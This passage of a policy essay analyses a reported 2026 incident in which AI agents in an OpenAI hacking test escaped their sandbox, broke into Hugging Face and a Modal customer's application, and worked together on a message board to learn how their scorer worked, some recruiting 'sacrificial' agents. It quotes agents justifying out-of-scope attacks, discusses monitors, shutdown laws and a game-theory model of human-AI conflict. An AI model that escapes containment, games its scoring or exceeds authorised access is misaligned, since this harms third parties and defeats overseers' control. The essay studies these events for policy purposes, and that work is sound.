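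California already has powers to investigate, but lawyers use them to win cases. The Attorney General can subpoena documents and witnesses when investigating a suspected violation of state law, and the state can demand evidence from OpenAI in its lawsuit. OpenAI's staff will answer as cautiously as they can, much of the evidence may stay confidential, and a settlement could end the process before the public learns anything.

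California could fill this gap with a power to compel records and testimony after any serious incident, even if nobody suspects a violation. That power would have let the state obtain the messages in which on-call staff advised against stopping the June run, and question the people who wrote them. Records would be easier to get than testimony, because a company can't withhold documents on the ground that they would incriminate it, but employees can refuse to answer questions for that reason. Some might refuse if they could still be prosecuted, and the state might have to promise not to use their answers against them. The power would also cover only companies within California's jurisdiction, though these include OpenAI and Anthropic.

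Combining the two models seems better than choosing between them. A small public body, set up by statute with a budget and the power to compel evidence, could decide which incidents to investigate and then appoint and pay outside experts such as METR. The developer would have no say in who investigated or what they asked. The experts would no longer need the developer's permission to start, though they would still be scarce and would still want good relations with the companies whose models they otherwise study.

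### Outside reviews since September

No such body exists yet, and the terms of voluntary reviews vary widely, even within one company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of an internal Anthropic document for METR. They saw only the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it deleted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

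METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic widened its access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members, who also received company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

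Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio and Accenture, and it is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it may be unclear how that rule applies, because Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

The wider access led to two METR publications on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with employee-like access, an outside reviewer was evidently willing to disagree in public.

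Readers can't easily check that kind of disagreement, though. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is more than readers usually get. But the public still has to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, which is very close to the problem Cotra had described six weeks earlier.

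Those reviews assess risk in general. The nearest successor to the Hugging Face inquiry is METR's investigation of the four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems. The terms Anthropic disclosed in September are much better than OpenAI's were. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. The investigation should also be easier, because there were only seven runs and no agents worked together. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

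Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a comparable investigation of how its agents took over the company's research cluster. In the RubyGems case, outsiders carried out the only public investigation, without OpenAI's help. They needed no permission and OpenAI could not delete anything, but they had to infer from package names and coding habits what the company could have looked up in its own records.

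## What rules could apply before a dangerous test is run?

Investigations and damages claims come too late to prevent a break-in. A rule that applied before a test would have to account for OpenAI's good reason for running ExploitGym without its usual safeguards. OpenAI found that the filters on its public models would have flagged the agents' work on the benchmark as unsafe, so leaving the filters on would have defeated the purpose of the test.

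Officials expect this kind of testing too. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, asks developers to draw out a model's full abilities so that they don't underestimate the risk. Britain's AI Security Institute runs hacking tests of its own. In Congress, the sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on emergency shutdowns, exempted "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means probing a system for weaknesses as an attacker would.)

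Banning these tests would leave developers and governments unsure what the models can do. Rules could still cover where a test runs, who monitors it and who can stop it. The main approaches differ most on the last point.

| Approach | Who could stop a test | What triggers action | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own plan | OpenAI's staff | An alert from its monitoring | Adopted in August, with parts still in development then |
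| Compulsory outside monitoring | Undecided | Nothing, since it is continuous | A proposal |
| Private verifiers (SB 813) | Nobody outside the developer | A developer chooses to hire one | Law signed, criteria due by 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident outside testing | In a House committee |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department, but only for access to a model | The government's view of the risk | Used in June |

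### OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI's plan requires a high-risk test to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one it runs on, behind two separate layers of network controls. The test must not reach the internet, either directly or through another system. This addresses the basic weakness in July, when the agents got out through Artifactory.

There is one exception. High-risk tests may still use a service that holds stored copies of internet material, and OpenAI lets some other research projects use the same service to fetch live pages. The service is therefore shared software with an internet connection, as Artifactory was. OpenAI has put many more controls around it, but agents that found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory would presumably look for flaws in this service too.

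OpenAI now also requires software to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 19 July, a security tool raised the alarm at 12:03, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents stole the credentials they used to read OpenAI's stored passwords and keys (14:43), took control of the machine running Artifactory (15:59) and created an administrator account (16:48). A pause within half an hour of the alarm would have prevented nearly all of this, provided that staff knew what to pause, but OpenAI connected the alert to ExploitGym only later. That is a good reason for the plan to also include a tool that can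 halt every run of a particular evaluation or type of agent at once.

The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because OpenAI describes it as part of its reasoning monitors and the June alert came from an ordinary security tool. The bigger problem is that the responders understood fairly well what the agents were doing and thought it acceptable. Someone who expects a hacking test to set off alerts could decide within 30 minutes that an accurate alert is a false alarm. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Those rules would have mattered on 7 July, but the people making the decisions will still work for OpenAI.

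OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face on 11 July. That could still have been too late for the Modal customer, whose application the agents took over on 9 July.

No outsider has to approve the plan or check that OpenAI follows it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security internally. California's SB 53 offers one way to make the promises binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. If OpenAI put the 30-minute rule in its framework, breaking the rule could cost it up to $1 million. But OpenAI decides what goes into the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and explains why.

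OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. A rival may not accept similar delays. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes a Google DeepMind employee who had signed an appeal to Washington for a way to slow the AI race. The employee asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" OpenAI's pause hadn't changed the employee's mind about government intervention, because in their view only the leading companies are in a position to slow down.

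### What OpenAI asked California to require

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's 21 August request to amend SB 53. OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to prevent models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

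The monitoring duty would probably have done more than any other proposal to change what happened in July. OpenAI already had suitable software but had not run it on these tests, and a legal duty would have made someone at the company responsible for making sure it ran.

The proposed definition is narrow, though. In late June the agents were attacking Artifactory, which ran on OpenAI's own machines, so a monitor built to detect only threats to third parties might have missed the takeover. OpenAI's second request would cover internal controls, but as a security standard, not something to monitor. A better definition would include any attempt by an agent to leave its test environment, since it has to get out before it can attack a third party.

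OpenAI's motives drew some scepticism. It had opposed Senator Wiener's first AI safety bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In an earlier letter to the governor, OpenAI wanted the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's Code of Practice. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's lobbying on the bill, found the company's new account of its support "a little funny", according to The Next Web. But he welcomed the request itself, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

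The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. The state had not amended SB 53 by early December.

### Monitors from outside the company

OpenAI's proposal would leave developers to monitor their own tests. On the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Salib wanted independent outsiders to monitor the tests continuously, whether or not the developer agreed.

Nuclear power offers a fairly close model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each plant. They work for the government, can go almost anywhere on the site, and report to the commission, which can order the plant to shut down. The METR team inside Anthropic also has broad access, but only because Anthropic invited it.

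An inspector at OpenAI would have had several chances to intervene. The best chance was between 5 July, when responders discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, and 7 July, when the tests resumed. An inspector with no stake in the test schedule would have had an obvious reason to ask why OpenAI was putting the agents back on a network with the same kind of connection.

Asking might not have been enough, since people at OpenAI had much of the relevant information and carried on. An inspector would also have needed some power to delay the restart. That power could be limited. For example, after a containment failure, the law could bar a developer from resuming the test until an outsider agreed that the agents could not get out. Biologists already accept a similar rule. Under guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health, a local committee must approve certain genetic experiments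 before they begin, and at least two of its members must come from outside the institution.

The amount of material is a harder problem. Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and no team of inspectors could have read them as they arrived. Outside inspectors would depend on monitoring software, quite possibly the developer's own, and would miss anything it failed to flag. The developer could easily send them a copy of every serious alert, and its staff would find it harder to dismiss an alert if they knew somebody else had seen it. In July, however, OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running, so they would have sent no alerts.

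Giving outsiders wide access to unreleased models also creates a security risk, since each person with access is another target for spies and thieves. Inspectors could reduce that risk by using the developer's equipment on its premises.

Salib doubted that monitoring would be enough against agents that try to hide what they are doing. That is a good argument for putting containment first, because even an agent that fools its monitor can't reach outside systems if the test environment has no network connection to them.

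### Verifiers that developers pay

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

The final law is much milder than that suggests. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria and decide when to suspend or remove a verifier. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and verifiers can't stop a test. A developer that ignores a standard published under the law isn't liable for that alone.

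California has considered stricter versions. An earlier draft of SB 813, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have set up a state commission and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard", but neither provision survived. In 2025, the legislature also removed a compulsory outside audit from SB 53, as the blogger nomadsvagabonds noted at the time in *The Safe Harbor Trap*. Developers wouldn't have had to undergo that audit until 2030.

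SB 813 came too late for the summer's events and probably wouldn't prevent a repeat. The audits it defines assess the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. California has no specific standard for containing a hacking test, so a verifier could give a developer a clean report without examining its sandbox. Verifiers would be much more useful if the state adopted such a standard. An expert who inspected OpenAI's test network in June might well have objected that every agent had the same login to a server with internet access.

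A developer has one reason to pay for an audit. If it is sued over harm from its AI, the court must treat an audit that meets a published standard as relevant, though not conclusive. This makes a favourable report valuable and creates a risk of capture, where verifiers come to serve the companies that pay them.

The law addresses the most obvious conflict of interest by barring verifiers from charging fees that depend on the result, though they may charge market rates. Verifiers must also be free of the developer's control and report relevant changes in their funding each year. The agency must consider conflicts of interest when it decides whether to remove a verifier. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with its own standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

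None of this stops a dissatisfied developer from hiring a more lenient verifier next year. Credit rating agencies had much the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. California could weaken verifiers' incentive to be lenient by charging developers a levy and assigning the verifiers itself. Capture could also begin earlier, when standards are written, because the working groups that advise on them must include engineers from competing AI companies. Sensible standards would be hard to write without these engineers, but the state will need enough expertise of its own to tell when they are protecting their employers.

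### A federal off switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. But the draft is dated 13 July, when not even OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, which probably explains why the bill fits the incident so badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) nevertheless calls the intrusion "the breach behind the bill".

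The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
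- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

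All four kinds of incident exclude testing. The department could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI would reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit and that the agents were still working on the test.

Even if the department won that argument, the bill would probably not have applied. It covers companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI never offered the internal research model to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July 2026, so it would have no 2025 revenue unless the department counted revenue from earlier GPT models. Read literally, the bill would exclude almost every new model in its first year, when the public knows least about it.

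The bill would also have done nothing before the break-in, because the Secretary can't issue an order until an incident has happened. By the time OpenAI knew about Hugging Face, it was already stopping the tests.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wanted it to pass before this Congress ends in early January. If the bill doesn't pass by then, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it.

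The federal government has already switched off AI models without any such law. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Officials thought the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu cites this episode in arguing for his bill. He objects that the government improvised with a trade rule that had no defined risk thresholds and left no option between inaction and a shutdown "felt around the world". Alan Rozenshtein, a senior editor at Lawfare, has argued that export controls already work as an unofficial kill switch and raise serious due process problems.

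That concern is justified. A company can't prepare for an order if it doesn't know what level of risk will trigger one, and an official with broad discretion could use it to punish a company for other reasons. Lieu's bill has clearly better procedures, since it specifies triggers, graduated measures and a right of appeal. But both approaches mainly govern who can use a model. Export restrictions on Sol would not have stopped OpenAI from running it on its own machines in California.

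### Is a shutdown power the wrong remedy?

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks legislators drew the wrong lesson from the intrusion. A week after OpenAI's announcement, she argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that it would be a mistake to conclude simply that "we need regulation".

Klonick argues that OpenAI's apology also works as an advertisement, because it describes models so capable and determined that they broke out of confinement. She doesn't suggest that OpenAI staged the attack. She worries that legislators who accept the company's description will look for a way to shut down an overpowerful machine, without addressing what she considers the real failures: OpenAI turned off its safeguards, built a poor sandbox and exposed another business to harm, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. She also warns that bad rules are hard to replace,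 and gives the example of cookie notices on websites.

Klonick wants Congress to "regulate the door" through compulsory incident reporting, independent audits of containment and testing, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal red-teaming. Anyone who thinks AI companies sometimes cut corners has reason to support these measures, even if they don't believe AI models are about to go rogue.

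The postmortems, which came out four weeks later, mostly strengthen her case. They revealed the June alert, the shared login and the monitoring software that OpenAI didn't use. They also complicate her claim that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and the agents found another through an unknown flaw. Training had also rewarded some models for going out of bounds. A security standard written only for careless companies could be too weak. A stronger standard should assume that the agents will search for new flaws, and require a second barrier that holds when the first one fails.

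The Kill Switch Act's sponsors exempted the activity that led to the intrusion, and Klonick pointed out that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover what developers do internally.

### Small developers and competing governments

Strict rules for testing could be expensive for a small company. Staffing an alert desk around the clock takes at least five people, allowing for holidays. If each person cost $250,000 a year, the desk would cost $1.25 million a year, which is trivial for OpenAI but could be a large part of a start-up's budget.

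Legislators usually deal with this by exempting smaller companies. Besides its revenue test, the Kill Switch Act applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. But a small company can also run a dangerous test. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

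Basing the duty on the test would make more sense. A rule could apply whenever a developer gives a highly capable agent a hacking task with its safeguards off. The developer could then either disconnect the test completely, which is often cheap, or pay for constant supervision. A small company would usually disconnect the test. OpenAI's own monitoring requirement already works partly this way, since it depends on what the model can do.

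Federal law may limit what states can require. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California probably could not then make SB 813's audits compulsory. It's less clear whether the bill would also stop states from requiring developers to monitor tests.

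On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override only less protective state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the new text had not been released by late November. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and says he would reject any bill that stops states from going further. OpenAI prefers what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Lehane wants that standard to include a mechanism for pausing development, and expects a chance to pass the standard early in 2027.

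A single national rule would spare developers from satisfying several governments at once. But if Congress blocked state rules before agreeing on federal ones, nobody would have authority over containment in the meantime. A federal minimum that lets states add their own requirements avoids that gap, though it would leave some duplication.

International commitments are looser. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If each company decides for itself when outside testing is appropriate, OpenAI could have made the same promise in June and still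 restarted ExploitGym on 7 July without breaking it.

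## Can law give AI agents themselves a reason to behave?

Safety rules, audits and damages claims put pressure on developers. In the episode by Frazier and colleagues, Salib doubted that oversight would be enough for agents that try to cheat their tests. He suggested that the law could also influence the agents directly, whether or not they are conscious.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), he and the philosopher Simon Goldstein had already argued that advanced AI systems should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Their aim is to protect humans. Whether such rights could have prevented anything in July depends on what the agents wanted and what they thought they could lose.

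### What the agents thought they were doing

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began. Over 90 per cent of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 20 per cent were taking part when one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and most of the rest joined within hours.

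The agents didn't hack Hugging Face by mistake. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that their actions went outside what was intended, and the investigators found none that thought the hack was part of the task. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

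A few agents set themselves limits. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another found a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided to do neither, though it kept using stolen credentials.

In the oddest case, an agent found email credentials in the hijacked application on Modal and considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked for consent on the message board. An agent called 38148C vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. 38148C was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and written the exploit that set off the attack.

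Hardly any agents thought of telling a human. Frazier put the number at three to eight, but Wijk and colleagues found three to six in about 1,300 transcripts, and none of those agents tried to do so. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to report and didn't look for one, and still others posted their concerns on the message board, where they reached only the agents causing the problem.

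An AI model sorted 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their reasons for joining, and an agent could have several. It found that 97 joined to get the scorer's source code, information about the scorer or direct access to it, and 89 joined to get task solutions or other agents' records. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail.

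These figures don't fit Salib's account very well. He said that many of the attackers knew they could never earn a reward and attacked for the sake of the collective, partly because other agents had browbeaten them into it. Agents did press one another to make sacrifices, but the cases Wijk and colleagues describe were experiments on the scorer and the target software, not the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attackers seem to have hoped to find something they could use themselves.

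### Nothing left to lose

The agents made the sacrifices because they mistakenly believed OpenAI was checking how they had obtained their flags. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the correct flag before earning it, because they expected the scorer to fail that agent.

In one project, agents tried to learn how the scorer worked by setting tripwires, scripts that would send a message to the board when the scorer ran. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so the agent could never use what its own tripwire found, and a faulty script might make the agent fail. Agents therefore recruited volunteers that were poisoned or had little budget left, which Wijk and colleagues describe as "sacrificial" agents. One poisoned agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another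 promised to crash its own target program in a related experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It appears to have given in after a third agent told it that it had no score left to lose and the result could save hundreds of others.

Economists would say that these agents faced no marginal deterrence. A penalty restrains people only if it would leave them worse off than they already expect to be. If robbery and murder carry the same sentence, a robber has no legal reason to spare a witness. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler's point that no harsher penalty is left to deter someone who already faces capital punishment.

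Suppose that an agent values a pass at 1 and a fail at 0, and that breaking a rule has an 80 per cent chance of costing it the pass. With invented numbers, the deterrent looks like this:

| The agent's position | Chance of passing if it obeys | Expected loss from breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable task, not poisoned | 50% | 0.40 |
| Very hard task, not poisoned | 5% | 0.04 |
| Impossible task, or poisoned | 0% | 0 |

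If the scorer caught every violation, the first agent's expected loss would rise to 0.50, but the last agent's would still be zero. Better detection can't deter an agent like the last one, though it can help OpenAI stop it.

One agent, known as 49903, made a similar calculation. It had invented the tripwires and was planning a riskier version that would have tampered with the scoring. It estimated that the tampering would help only in a scenario with a probability below 5 per cent, while the risk of ruining its own result might be over 20 per cent. It deleted the tripwire minutes before submitting. The risk of losing its result changed its behaviour, although it acted out of caution rather than honesty, since that result apparently depended on a flag it had obtained by cheating.

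A rule that permanently fails an agent for seeing the wrong thing therefore leaves that agent with no reason to obey any other rule. A developer could restore some restraint by giving partial credit to an agent that stops and reports that its task is impossible or that it has seen the answer, much as courts often reduce the sentence of an offender who confesses. The credit would have to be small, or agents would give up too easily. OpenAI could try this without a new law by offering the credit to half the agents in a disconnected test and counting how many in each half tried to get out.

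### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to a much bigger conflict. They consider AI systems that have goals humans don't want, can predict how people will react, and are strong enough to have some chance of escaping control but not to be sure of winning. Under present law such a system is property, and its owner has every reason to shut it down or retrain it. The system can expect this however well it behaves, so the threat of punishment gives it no further reason to behave.

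They model the conflict as a game between humans and AI in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and an attack by AI is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. The numbers stand for how much each side gets of what it wants.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
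| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans therefore do better by attacking in either case, and so does the AI. Both sides attack and end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of rational choices that leave everyone worse off.

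Salib and Goldstein show that a right not to be deleted can work in their game, but only narrowly. Suppose humans keep exploiting the AI but treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would be possible. The AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 2,999, and they would do better by leaving it alone. Such a right also requires humans to give something up every day, so the AI would have good reason to expect them to repeal it.

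Contracts are different because both sides gain. In the paper's example, a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer. If the buyer pays 3, each ends up with 3. Without an enforceable contract, the buyer is tempted to take the goods without paying and the seller to take the money without delivering, so the trade may never happen. A court that enforces the contract removes the temptation. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked.

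The two sides couldn't just sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, and the gains add up. If each side gains 3 per trade, it has 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking a peaceful opponent. The AI also needs property rights, so that nobody can confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue, so that nobody can force it into a bargain by threatening to destroy it. Corporations already have all these rights.

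Salib and Goldstein support the idea with research on human conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These studies are encouraging, but the people in them expected to keep living beside one another.

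The arithmetic depends heavily on that expectation. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than immediate ones) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But suppose each trade has some chance of being the last. If that chance is more than about 1 in 1,667, the expected total is less than 5,000. At 1 per cent, it is only 300. Larger gains would solve the problem, since trades worth 100 each would bring in 10,000 at the same 1 per cent risk, and Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are only illustrative. The argument therefore requires trade between humans and AI to be very valuable or very durable. Contracts also leave mutual attack as a possible outcome, because if one side is going to attack, the other still does better by attacking too. Each side therefore has to believe that the other would rather trade.

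Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could sell their labor because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't use up chips. If it is short of electricity, however, it might prefer to take the electricity that people need, and they accept that their model would then fail.

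### Agents that obey the law by design

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. (Ramakrishnan is the Yale professor who favours negligence as the main basis for AI liability.) The four are most concerned about high-stakes work such as government, where an official could otherwise order agents to do things that human staff would refuse. The agents would have to comply with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Programmers wouldn't need to translate statutes into code, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

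The law would impose duties directly on the agents, without necessarily giving them rights. This would close a loophole. The Ninth Circuit has called an AI agent a tool and not a person, so an agent looking for a legal technicality might conclude that the CFAA doesn't apply to it.

Salib and Goldstein assume that developers will fail to give AI systems the intended goals, and ask how humans could coexist with those systems. But the proposal by O'Keefe and his co-authors depends on developers successfully instilling at least one goal, obeying the law.

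It is legal to attack software with the owner's permission but not to break into Hugging Face, so a law-following agent could have tried its hardest on ExploitGym and left everyone else's systems alone.

But many of the agents in July already knew roughly what was off limits and went ahead anyway. Teaching them more law wouldn't have helped much. They would have had to give it more weight than their score, and OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for exceeding their limits.

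Obeying the law also wouldn't make an agent report an attack, because American law generally doesn't require people who learn of a crime to report it. An agent could have fully complied by declining to join the attack and telling nobody. Developers would have to instruct agents to report such things to a human and give them an easy way to do it.

The agents could follow rules that they had a reason to follow, and many respected one another's rules more than OpenAI's. On the message board they developed conventions such as HOLD and VETO, and they recognised particular agents as the owners of shared files. When one owner went silent and its file disappeared, another agent tested its own copy and announced a countdown to give others time to object before it uploaded the replacement. The owner later returned and thanked it. The system didn't always work. One agent proposed something risky and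 gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it.

### Could property and contracts have worked in July?

Salib and Goldstein propose rights only for AI that can resist humans for a time, and they class the systems of early 2026 as too weak for that because their owners can turn them off. OpenAI's agents were probably too weak as well. They went unnoticed for days, but they had no defence once OpenAI began stopping their runs. The incident is still a useful test of the proposal's assumptions, because these agents pursued goals, made plans and worked together.

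The agents' short lives are a serious problem. Each agent had a fixed budget and kept track of how much was left. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation holds only if there is no predetermined last trade. In a final trade, neither side has future business to protect. Both sides can foresee this, which undermines cooperation in the trade before it, and so on back to the first. An agent with two days to run would also have little use for savings, unless it cared about whoever inherited them.

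Some agents apparently did care. PHASEONE10841, which had started the main message board, passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Agents mostly helped each other without asking for anything in return, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any of them free-riding on the others' work. A few made bargains. One offered to watch over another's doctored copy of a target program if the other would do the same for it, and the other agreed. The two could evidently make a deal without a court, though neither seems to have had much reason to break it.

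It is also unclear who would own the property. A court could treat every run as a separate party, or all the copies of a model as one. Salib and Goldstein leave the question open but find it plausible that copies with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. Treating the copies as one party would solve the problem of short lives, because a model can outlast its runs. But a fine for one agent's break-in would then fall on thousands of copies that had nothing to do with it. The July agents also weren't perfectly united, since they sometimes overwrote each other's work and complained about it.

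The agents even had trouble telling one another apart. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A signature could prove that two messages came from the same agent, but not which agent it was, and at least one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking it. To enforce a contract, courts would need something much more reliable, such as a public register that ties each key to a particular run and its developer.

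The agents' goals fit the proposal worst of all. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system that wants to discover prime numbers. Because there are infinitely many, it would always have a use for more computing power and for the people who could supply it. OpenAI's agents wanted to pass one test within a few days. Only OpenAI could have sold them a pass, and they were trying to fool OpenAI. Money might have let them rent a server instead of hijacking somebody else's, but it wouldn't have bought them details of how the scorer worked, which they were looking for at Hugging Face.

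### Why not leave the duties with developers?

A simpler solution is to hold developers responsible for what their agents do and give the agents no legal role. OpenAI chose the training, the test and the sandbox, and it can pay damages. An agent that owns nothing can't pay them, and a developer might want to shift the blame to it.

Salib and Goldstein would welcome stronger rules for people who misuse AI, but they argue that a system built to hold humans accountable will fail once AI can operate without human oversight. That would be true of an agent that had copied itself onto machines its developer couldn't reach, or whose developer no longer existed, but it wasn't true in July, when the agents depended on OpenAI's computers. For now, developer liability looks like the better tool, because it falls on someone who can retrain the model and repair the sandbox. It also avoids the marginal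 deterrence problem, since OpenAI has plenty to lose.

Another objection is that rights would make AI harder to control. An agent with a bank account could rent computers, hire people and become more powerful without breaking any law. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely to end badly than it seems. They argue that if rights change an AI system's behaviour at all, the expected effect is to make conflict less likely, because the system has more to gain from peace. Property would also make punishment possible, since a court can fine a system that owns something, so they see rights as a precondition for imposing duties on AI.

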